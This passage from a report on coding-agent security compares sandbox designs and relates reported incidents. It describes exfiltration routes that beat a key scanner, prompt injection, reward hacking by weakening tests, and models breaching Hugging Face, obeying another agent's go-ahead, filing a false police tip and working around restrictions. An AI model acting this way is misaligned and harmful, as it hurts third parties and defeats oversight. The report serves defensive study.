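Two attacks succeeded against every configuration, including all 14 variations. Both sent an access key to a server on the allowlist, one in encoded form and the other split across two requests. ZTAC's broker scans outgoing requests for text that looks like a key. This catches careless leaks, but no list of patterns can cover every way of disguising a key.

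Commey suggests that a system could track sensitive data from the file to the outgoing request, or that the operator could make sure no single agent has both the secrets and a way to send them out. The second remedy is Willison's advice about the lethal trifecta, and it is much easier to apply today, since an agent fixing a test, for example, seldom needs the production key.

### What object checks cost the developer

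ZTAC completed 43 of 46 ordinary operations, with eight approval prompts. It finished only four of seven complete jobs, while the simpler configurations finished all seven. It couldn't create a Python virtual environment, run a build that starts other programs, or commit all edited files in one step. Many real test suites start other programs, so the developer with the failing test might not be able to use ZTAC at all. Commey notes that to let programs start others safely, ZTAC would have to guarantee that every program ends when the request that started it ends.

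The rules for planted files have the same weakness as other lists of protected files. They also can't distinguish safe changes from harmful ones in a test or build file that the agent is supposed to edit, and the developer will eventually run that file outside the cell.

While building the attacks and reviewing the code, Commey found eight flaws in ZTAC itself and fixed them all. Seven were gaps between a name and the object it referred to. For instance, an early version tied an approval to the text of the request, so an agent could redirect a link after the reviewer had agreed. Commey was looking for this kind of mistake and still made it seven times, so vendors who aren't looking for it have probably made it more often.

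### ClawLess: permissions as formulas

In ZTAC, tests showed whether the rules worked. *ClawLess* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, April 2026) expresses its rules as logical formulas, so a program can check a configuration for mistakes before the agent starts. It assumes that agents can attack any security mechanism and that something will eventually turn them malicious.

The formulas use a few symbols:

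- *E* is the set of everything the system controls, such as files, processes, network connections and devices. *e* is any one of these, and *f* is a file.
- *Sandbox*, *Agent* and *Monitor* are three scopes, in order of increasing trust. Downloaded scripts run in the sandbox, and the monitor is the trusted software that enforces the rules.
- *P(e, Agent)* is the set of permissions that the agent has for *e*, and likewise for the other scopes.
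- ∀ means "for every", ∈ means "in", ⊆ means "is contained in" and ⇒ means "implies".

There are five permissions. *Read* and *Write* have their usual meanings. *Append* allows a scope to add to a file without overwriting it. *Visible* allows it to refer to something without seeing the contents. *NoExec* forbids it to run the file. Lu and colleagues count this restriction as a permission because a more trusted scope should run less foreign code.

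The first rule is that permissions can only shrink from the monitor to the agent and from the agent to the sandbox:

> ∀*e* ∈ *E*: *P(e, Sandbox)* ⊆ *P(e, Agent)* ⊆ *P(e, Monitor)*

The second is that the agent may refer to a credential but not read or change it:

> ∀*f* ∈ *E*: *Credential(f)* ⇒ *P(f, Agent)* = {*Visible*}

*Credential(f)* is true if the file holds a credential. Suppose the developer with the failing test chooses these settings:

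| File | Sandbox | Agent | Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| The failing test | {Read} | {Read, Write, NoExec} | {Read, Write, NoExec} |
| The GitHub token | { } | {Visible} | {Read, Visible} |

For the test, {Read} is contained in the agent's set, which equals the monitor's, so the first rule holds. The agent can edit the test but must run it in the sandbox. For the token, the empty set is contained in {Visible}, which is contained in {Read, Visible}. The agent's set is exactly {Visible}, so the second rule holds too.

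Suppose the test needs to log in to GitHub, and the developer lets the sandbox read the token. The sandbox's set, {Read}, isn't contained in the agent's set, {Visible}, so the first rule fails. The developer could fix this by letting the agent read the token too, but then the agent's set is {Read, Visible} and the second rule fails. No setting lets the test read the token without breaking one of the two rules.

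The formulas also have a flaw. A third rule requires *NoExec* in the agent's set for everything in *E*, to force downloaded scripts into the sandbox. The agent's set for a token would then have to contain both *NoExec* and nothing but *Visible*, which is impossible. Taken literally, the rules therefore reject every configuration that includes a credential. Lu and colleagues presumably meant the agent's set to be {*Visible*, *NoExec*}, with *NoExec* in the monitor's set too.

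A more practical problem is how the agent would use a token it can't read. Lu and colleagues translate *Visible* into permission to look up details such as a file's size. They don't describe a component that would add the token to a request, though a credential proxy could do that.

ClawLess can also change permissions during a session. An agent loses its outgoing connections once it reads a sensitive file. This is less restrictive than banning them from the start, but the connection to the model's provider would need an exemption, or the agent would stop working as soon as it read the file.

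ClawLess enforces the rules by translating them into checks on system calls, using gVisor and small monitoring programs in the Linux kernel. The paper reports no tests or overheads. The formal check can show that a configuration obeys the rules, but not that the translation is correct or that gVisor has no flaws. Lu and colleagues assume that the software is flawless, though they acknowledge that no software is.

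### Tracekit Box: a decision and a signature at every exit

*Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) leaves the agent very few ways out of its sandbox. Each job runs in a microVM with no network card. The VM can communicate only through a few channels on the host, which Ghosh calls doors. These carry commands, outgoing connections, secrets, calls to the model and the finished changes.

A separate program, the signer, must approve each command started from the host, each connection and each changed file before it can go ahead. The signer signs a record of each decision and each use of a secret. The agent can't reach the signer, and if the signer stops responding, nothing more can run or connect.

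Removing the network card closes a gap that filters can miss. According to Ghosh, OpenAI reported in September 2026 that an agent in a training sandbox had reached an outside chatbot through DNS, the system that looks up the addresses of domain names. In Tracekit Box, the host makes these lookups because the VM can't, and it looks up a domain that isn't on the allowlist only after the signer and a person agree.

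The agent works on a copy of the project that leaves out files likely to hold credentials. When the job ends, the developer receives the agent's changes as a patch and decides whether to apply it. Changes to build workflows and editor tasks need separate permission, which prevents a planted task from running in the developer's editor moments after the agent writes it, as could happen in some of the products that Pillar tested.

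All 13 of Ghosh's end-to-end checks passed. A demonstration run produced 102 signed records of events, including seven commands and 39 connections. Tests with malformed data found nine flaws in the software, which have since been fixed. The worst could have sent a real secret to the wrong server while the record showed the approved one. It would have been harder to detect than the similar flaw in Docker Sandboxes.

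A valid record proves only that nobody has altered it since the signer produced it. The job may still have been harmful, and the record omits programs that the agent started inside the VM. Ghosh also reports that nobody has yet put a capable agent in the sandbox and told it to escape.

### Airlock: keeping the supervisor out of the agent's reach

Claude Cowork's check on uploads can fail if the agent takes over its VM. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the agent has taken over its VM and that the host may also be malicious. It puts the supervisor, which holds the policy and the credentials, in a second VM. The processor isolates the two VMs from each other and from the host.

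The agent's VM has no network or storage of its own, so every request must go through the supervisor's VM. Even an agent that controls its own kernel can't change the policy or read the stored credentials. But this protection relies on the processor, its firmware and the supervisor's software. It also doesn't cover misuse of an approved service, so preventing the Cowork leak would still require a separate check on which account receives the files.

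### SideKernel: a sandbox that people might use

Prasakis designed SideKernel, a microVM sandbox for Macs, around the reasons people gave for avoiding sandboxes. In his survey, eight of the 33 current and former sandbox users had struggled with networking, eight with setting everything up from scratch, and seven with sharing files. Of the 35 respondents who had never used a sandbox, 21 had never considered using one.

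SideKernel starts with one command, copies in the user's Claude Code plugins and automatically connects network ports to the laptop. A credential proxy on the host supplies the Claude login. The user can block all outgoing traffic except to Anthropic's API, but files leaked from Cowork through that same domain. Whether the same leak would work here depends on what the proxy does with a key that the agent supplies.

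Some of this convenience weakens security. Prasakis accepts that a malicious agent could open a port on the laptop and offer a harmful service there. Users can also save the VM's state for later sessions, which would probably preserve anything a misled agent had installed.

In Prasakis's comparison of 23 features, SideKernel and Docker Sandboxes each had 19, and three other sandboxes had 12. The tests covered features such as pasting an image into a session or keeping installed packages after a restart, so the scores measure convenience and are weak evidence of security. Prasakis acknowledges that he both developed and evaluated SideKernel, which has had no formal security review.

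### Agent-native filesystems: undoing the damage

A sandbox has to let the agent change files in its workspace, and agents do a lot of damage there. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of agents misusing files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 158 describe confirmed harm, 49 demonstrate an attack and 83 describe a weakness.

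Agents overwrote files in 44% of the 207 reports of harm or attacks and deleted files in 39%. The other 17% concerned leaked secrets. About 42% of the reports involved harm outside the project folder. In reports that mentioned the agent's reaction, the agent had usually carried on as if nothing had happened. In those that mentioned recovery, 40% of users had permanently lost something.

The reports also contain many complaints about permissions. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval, and in 31, the approval prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. Another 41 involved sandboxes that blocked legitimate work or failed to protect files inside them. People are more likely to report disasters than uneventful sessions, so the figures don't measure how often agents destroy files. The reports are better evidence of how it happens, although many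 predate current models.

Zhong and colleagues propose an agent-native filesystem. Their Linux version, YoloFS, keeps the agent's changes separate from the real files until the user accepts them. After each command, the agent sees which files have changed and can return to an earlier state. Reading a secret can't be undone, so YoloFS asks the user before the agent opens a file outside the permitted folders.

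YoloFS was tested with Claude Code on 11 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command also did hidden damage. Claude Code noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, it accepted the changes as part of the job, even when a deployment script deleted the source folder. The real files were still intact, but the user would have had to spot the problem in the final review. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten of the 11 tasks and asked the user in the other.

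On 112 routine tasks, Claude Code needed an average of 0.4 answers from the user per task with YoloFS and 0.9 without it, and the success rate was about the same. Codex also averaged 0.4. YoloFS prompts the user about a file rather than a command, so one answer covers every command that touches the file.

YoloFS would also help against files planted for an editor, because they wouldn't reach the editor until the user accepted the changes. It doesn't control the network, so it would have to run alongside a sandbox that does.

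### Overheads and the case for independent tests

Only three of the six designs come with measured overheads:

| Design | Measured cost | Test machine |
|---|---|---|
| ZTAC | About 4 ms per request; a short Python program took 26.4 ms instead of 8.0 ms | One Mac |
| Airlock | Network throughput fell by 51–70%; file performance fell by less than 15% | A development board that approximates the intended hardware |
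| YoloFS | Reading and writing a large file stayed within 2% of normal speed; accepting over 100,000 changed files took 3.5 seconds | A Linux server |
| ClawLess, Tracekit Box, SideKernel | None reported | – |

Most of these delays are negligible compared with the seconds a model takes to answer. The drop in Airlock's network speed might matter for a job that downloads large packages.

All the test results for these designs come from the people who built them. An outside team could start by running Commey's attacks against current versions of Claude Code and Codex, since the configuration that 56 of them succeeded against only imitated such products. Commey has published the attacks and the code. The test used a single small project, so larger ones would be worth adding.

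Independent testers would also use attackers who have studied the design. A capable agent told to escape could keep looking for new ways out, which fixed scripts can't do. The tests so far have also left out real reviewers. Commey simulated a reviewer who approved every request during ordinary work, and the program that Zhong and colleagues used chose "allow" whenever it could. ZTAC held 14 attacks for a person to review, and a study with developers who don't know which requests are harmful would show how many of those attacks they would approve.

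## Comparisons with game-playing agents, browsers and human contractors

People often explain coding agents by comparing them with something older, such as a game-playing agent that finds a loophole, a browser that runs strangers' code, a program tricked into misusing its authority, or a contractor who follows a bad instruction. Each comparison suggests a defence, but only some of these defences work for coding agents. The others would leave the developer's keys as exposed as before.

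### Agents that play for points

In *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), OpenAI describes an agent it trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course but none for completing it. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet the agent scored 20% more on average than human players.

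In specification gaming, also called reward hacking, an agent does well on the measure that people wrote down without doing what they wanted. *Defining and characterizing reward gaming* mentions an automatically evolved circuit that picked up radio signals from nearby computers instead of producing its own. The researchers running the experiment had presumably not thought of those computers as part of it.

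A coding agent may likewise treat its surroundings as part of the task. If the goal is a passing test, the agent can repair the code, but it can also weaken the test or write a function that hard-codes the value the test expects. The developer can stop the agent from weakening the test by making the test file read-only, but somebody has to read the code to notice a hard-coded value.

Better scoring helps only up to a point. *Defining and characterizing reward gaming* calls two scoring rules unhackable if an agent can never gain on one while doing worse on the other. One rule might represent what the developer wants and the other what the test measures. If the agent can choose any strategy, including partly random ones, two rules that rank strategies differently can be unhackable only if one of them gives every strategy the same score. If the agent has only a finite set of strategies, useful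 unhackable pairs do exist. This result concerns abstract strategies, not file permissions, but it gives some support to limiting an agent's options as well as improving its tests.

The boat-racing agent could affect only the game. It had no one's credentials, and the course was reset for the next race. OpenAI could fairly call its behaviour "harmless and amusing" in that setting, though it also warned that the same problem could lead to dangerous actions elsewhere.

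### When the surroundings belong to someone else

In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test left their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the models ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and obtained some private data and credentials for Hugging Face's messaging platform. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI says its products and customer data were unaffected.

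OpenAI illustrates its account with the boat race, which is similar in that the models were also pursuing a score. The boat did earn points, but most of the agents' scores did not benefit from their extra effort. These agents had already cheated to get the answer the test asked for, and they wrongly believed the grader would also check how they had found it. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) had reported in July that the stolen information helped the models score higher, but OpenAI's later account is more detailed and probably more reliable on this point.

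The test's difficulty also contributed. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another came from those 198. An agent that can't finish a job and has no acceptable way to stop has a reason to keep widening its search for a solution.

Three months later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed that Claude had acted on real websites in unintended ways, such as submitting sensitive forms and accessing data that required a token or a fee. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and perform sample tasks on randomly chosen web pages, and it sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder.

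According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police learned of the July tip only when Anthropic told them in October. They found it marked as spam, and nobody had forwarded it to investigators. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact, and rates the behaviour as significantly less severe than its earlier cybersecurity incidents. That seems right for the tip, but the outcome depended on how the police handled it. If an investigator had taken it seriously, Anthropic couldn't have recovered the lost time by restarting the evaluation.

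### What the two companies changed

OpenAI quarantined the weights of the model mainly responsible and paused some of its training. Its largest planned training run was still on hold in August. It is building more isolated sandboxes with tighter limits on internet access. It now monitors the written reasoning of models at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol or above whenever they use tools in reinforcement-learning training or evaluations. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI is also training models to stop or ask for clarification when a task is broken or impossible.

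*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut live web access for its internal evaluations, notified the government agencies involved and began changing its training. Anthropic classes most of the behaviour as "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't finish a task.

OpenAI's follow-up tests suggest that a developer using a finished product faces much less risk than the July test created. In July, the models ran without most of the protections that customers get. When OpenAI repeated the test with the ordinary ChatGPT system prompt and harness, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. OpenAI also says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI improved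 that monitoring using what it learned from the investigation, so it may work less well on a new kind of incident.

Outside experts mostly criticised the containment. In *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Joshua Saxe of Abundant Security suggests that OpenAI should have physically separated the test from other networks with an air gap. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute told Booth that the environment was never truly sealed, because the models could connect to a package download service. She has audited systems at nuclear plants, which often use air gaps.

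A developer can't air-gap an agent whose model runs on a company's servers. The nearest practical equivalent is the default in Codex's cloud version, which installs packages before the agent starts and then cuts off the agent's internet access. This works for the failing test if the test doesn't need internet access.

### "Rogue" or "cheating"

Headlines in July described the OpenAI agent as having gone rogue. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, rejected the word. He told Stokel-Walker that the agent did what OpenAI had asked, and "its way out of it was to cheat, basically." Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, thought "rogue" was accurate if it meant behaviour far outside what OpenAI intended, not that the model had developed malicious goals. He said breaking into another company was clearly not an acceptable way to complete the task.

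OpenAI's account, published a month later, partly supports both Woodward and Hobbhahn. Looking up answers was a main cause of the intrusion, which fits Woodward's description. But some agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorised and went ahead anyway. Others drifted away from their own tasks and gathered access and credentials that might be useful to the group. "Cheating" explains how the incident started, but it poorly describes an agent that has stopped working on its own test. Hobbhahn's sense of "rogue" better describes the later stages.

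The choice of word matters because it may lead people to different remedies. If the models merely cheated, OpenAI could fix the test and the scoring. If Hobbhahn is right, the models also need limits that hold whatever they are trying to do. The July case supports having both, but a developer with a failing test controls only the limits.

### A real network that looked like a game

The game comparison can also fail because a model is wrong about its environment. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four evaluations in which Claude gained unauthorised access to outside companies' systems. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had given Claude access to the real internet.

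A better description of the setting might not have stopped Claude Mythos 5 from taking offensive actions. When researchers edited one transcript to make it clearer that the setting wasn't a simulation, Anthropic found that the model still took them, while acknowledging a greater chance of real harm. Anthropic considers this behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs Claude to carry out a cyberattack. That is a fair point about the failed test, but it doesn't address the misconfiguration, which somebody should have caught by trying to reach the internet from inside the sandbox before starting the evaluation.

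The comparison with game-playing agents supports giving coding agents tests they can't alter, a workspace the developer can restore, and an acceptable way to give up. But unlike restarting a game, restoring a coding agent's workspace doesn't repair everything. It brings back deleted files, but it doesn't retrieve a copied key or withdraw a form that someone else has already received.

### A browser keeps strangers apart

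Like a coding agent, a browser handles material from strangers on a machine full of private data. It runs code from every site the user opens, but confines that code in a sandbox and keeps sites apart with the same-origin policy, rather than asking the user to judge each script.

The browser's sandbox suits coding agents, and so does having it on by default. Few people would accept a browser that gave web pages full access to the disk until the user changed a setting. Codex's defaults are closer to a browser's in this respect than Claude Code's are.

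The model has no equivalent of a browser's separation between sites. It receives the developer's request and a stranger's comment in the bug tracker as parts of one text. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, contrasts prompt injection with SQL injection, an attack in which text typed into a website runs as a command in its database.

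Developers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the user's text to the database separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. Similarly, a browser can enforce its policy because it tracks which site each script came from and can refuse a request on that basis. A harness can also label outside text before the model reads it. According to David C, this makes attacks harder, but the model may still follow an instruction labeled "data".

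He recommends that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's, a rule that came out of an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista. This is the closest thing to a same-origin policy for agents. It suits an agent that sorts email from strangers, because that agent shouldn't be able to use privileged tools. It suits a coding agent less well, because after reading a stranger's bug report, the agent could do only what the stranger can do and could no longer edit the project it was meant to repair.

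A second agent can do the reading instead. Anthropic notes that it can return structured facts, such as a version number or an error code, without the raw text, so the main agent never sees the planted sentence. But Anthropic warns against trusting the helper's answer more than the page it came from. If a planted instruction got into the answer, the main agent would then trust it more than if it had read it on the page.

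There are two other differences that browser users might not expect:

- **Closing the session may not end the problem.** Agents increasingly keep notes and project instructions between sessions. If an agent saves a planted instruction there, every later session loads it again. Starting afresh protects the developer only if the saved material is clean too.
- **An old approval may cover new behaviour.** A browser applies the same limits to a site whose code changed overnight. A remote tool can also change after the developer approves it, but the approval may stay in force. Docker's CVE-2026-136998 was a similar failure involving updated kits. Anthropic advises people to try tools from outside its reviewed directory on fake data first, which is sensible but won't reveal a change that comes later.

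The comparison therefore supports keeping separate sources in separate contexts and setting limits that don't depend on a tool's past behavior. Using a browser doesn't necessarily give an agent the browser's protections. The same-origin policy doesn't stop the agent from copying text between tabs, and the flaws in coding tools' built-in browsers showed that vendors can also weaken the ordinary rules.

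### The confused deputy

Computer security used the term "confused deputy" for a program led to misuse its authority decades before language models. Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy* tells what he calls a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, which translated source code into runnable programs, let users name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also collected usage statistics, so the company let it write to the compiler's own folder, which also held the billing records. When a user named the billing file as the destination for debugging output, the compiler overwrote the records.

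No single step broke the rules. Users could choose an output file, and the compiler could write in its folder. Hardy traces the fault to the compiler having authority from two sources, the user and the company, with no way to express which of them it meant to use. The case of an agent misled into deleting a GitHub branch has the same structure up to a point:

| | Tymshare's compiler | A coding agent with the developer's GitHub access |
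|---|---|---|
| Who names the target | The user | Whoever wrote the planted text |
| Whose authority the program uses | The company's | The developer's |
| What is lost | Billing records | A branch in another repository |
| Can a programmer specify which authority each action uses? | Yes, after a redesign | Only outside the model |

Hardy rejects the obvious fixes. If the compiler checked for the name of the billing file, someone would have to update the check for every other sensitive file. Tymshare added a way for a program to choose between its two authorities, but some programs needed more than two. When Hardy last wrote down the conditions for opening a file, they contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

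His solution was the capability, a reference that both identifies an object and grants the right to use it. The compiler would hold one capability for the statistics file, and the user would pass the compiler another for the debugging output. Typing the name of the billing file would achieve nothing, because the name does not grant the right to use the file.

This is good advice for coding agents. A broad GitHub token is nearly the opposite of a capability, since it grants authority over many repositories and leaves the agent to name one. A token for a single repository roughly approximates a capability, and Commey's one-time approvals, each tied to one request and one object, come closer.

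But capabilities can't protect the model the way they protected the compiler. The compiler's programmers knew which line wrote statistics and which wrote debugging output, so they could attach the right capability to each. A model decides what to do from everything in its context, so a planted instruction could still lead it to copy a private issue into a public comment, using a valid capability for each step.

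David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies. Developers can fix an ordinary program that has this flaw, as Docker fixed the proxy that sent keys to the wrong server. With a language model, he argues, they can only reduce the likelihood and impact of the confusion. He says they should assume that an attacker might use the agent's tools directly, and enforce limits with software that doesn't rely on the model. If the remaining risk is intolerable, the job may not suit a language model. He also recommends watching for failed tool calls, because attackers usually need several tries.

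Newer models resist most planted instructions, so a model can be "confusable" without being confused often. He argues that the risk won't reach zero, and Rehberger's reported success against auto mode is consistent with that.

The agent could be made to declare whose authority it is using before each action, as in Tymshare's repair, but a program that enforces permissions shouldn't rely on that declaration. A misled agent would probably name the developer, because it has taken the planted text for the developer's request. The declaration could still help someone reading the log later.

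### The contractor with a plausible request

After its February 2026 phishing exercise, Anthropic argued that a human contractor with the same script would also have sent out the credentials. Nobody tested a contractor, so this is a guess. Some contractors would probably have complied, as the employee who pasted in the prompt did. Others might have wondered why a routine setup had to send a password file to an outside address.

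The comparison with a contractor is useful because even an honest contractor can cause harm by acting on a request they believe is legitimate, and a background check doesn't prevent that. Companies limit the risk with measures that have direct equivalents for agents: a separate account, access to one project, no production keys, an end date, and a second person who approves sensitive changes. In the failing-test example, the first four measures would leave very little for an attacker to steal through a pasted phishing prompt. Approval by a second person helps only if that person hasn't read the same convincing email.

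Contractors differ from agents most clearly when they get stuck. A contractor who can't get access to something will usually call the client. In July, OpenAI's agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that appeared impossible. A contractor also normally knows who the client is. OpenAI describes an agent that held back from running unauthorised code at Hugging Face until another agent posted a go-ahead and a six-minute deadline. It then treated the message as authorisation, although the other agent had no authority to give it. People sometimes give in to similar pressure from con artists. OpenAI is now building training exercises to teach its models to distrust such instructions.

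A few agents recognised the activity as hacking and refused to take part. The models could therefore exercise the judgement people hope for in a contractor, but they did so inconsistently, and one agent's refusal didn't stop the others.

A mistake also does more harm when many people use the same agent. Someone who wants to deceive a hundred contractors has to persuade each of them, and they may react differently and warn each other. But an attacker can send one tested prompt to any number of the agent's users. In Anthropic's exercise, the prompt worked almost every time, and few confidence tricks are that reliable.

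Some ordinary ways of managing contractors would make an agent seem safer than it is. A human contractor can be penalized for misuse under a contract, but an agent has no money or professional reputation to lose, so the penalty falls on its user or maker. Warning an agent or asking it to explain itself is also less reliable than doing the same with a person.

Track records are harder to judge. A company might reasonably give a contractor more access after a year of good work, and Anthropic has done something similar with Claude. A year before it described its containment work, it would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, but it now grants such access routinely. However, a vendor can replace the model behind an agent overnight, and the old record may not apply to the new model. Even a reliable record only shows that failures are rare. Anthropic separates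 the likelihood of a failure from the damage it could do, and finds that the potential damage grows as Claude gets more access. An agent that repairs tests doesn't need the production password, even if it has repaired a hundred of them without trouble.
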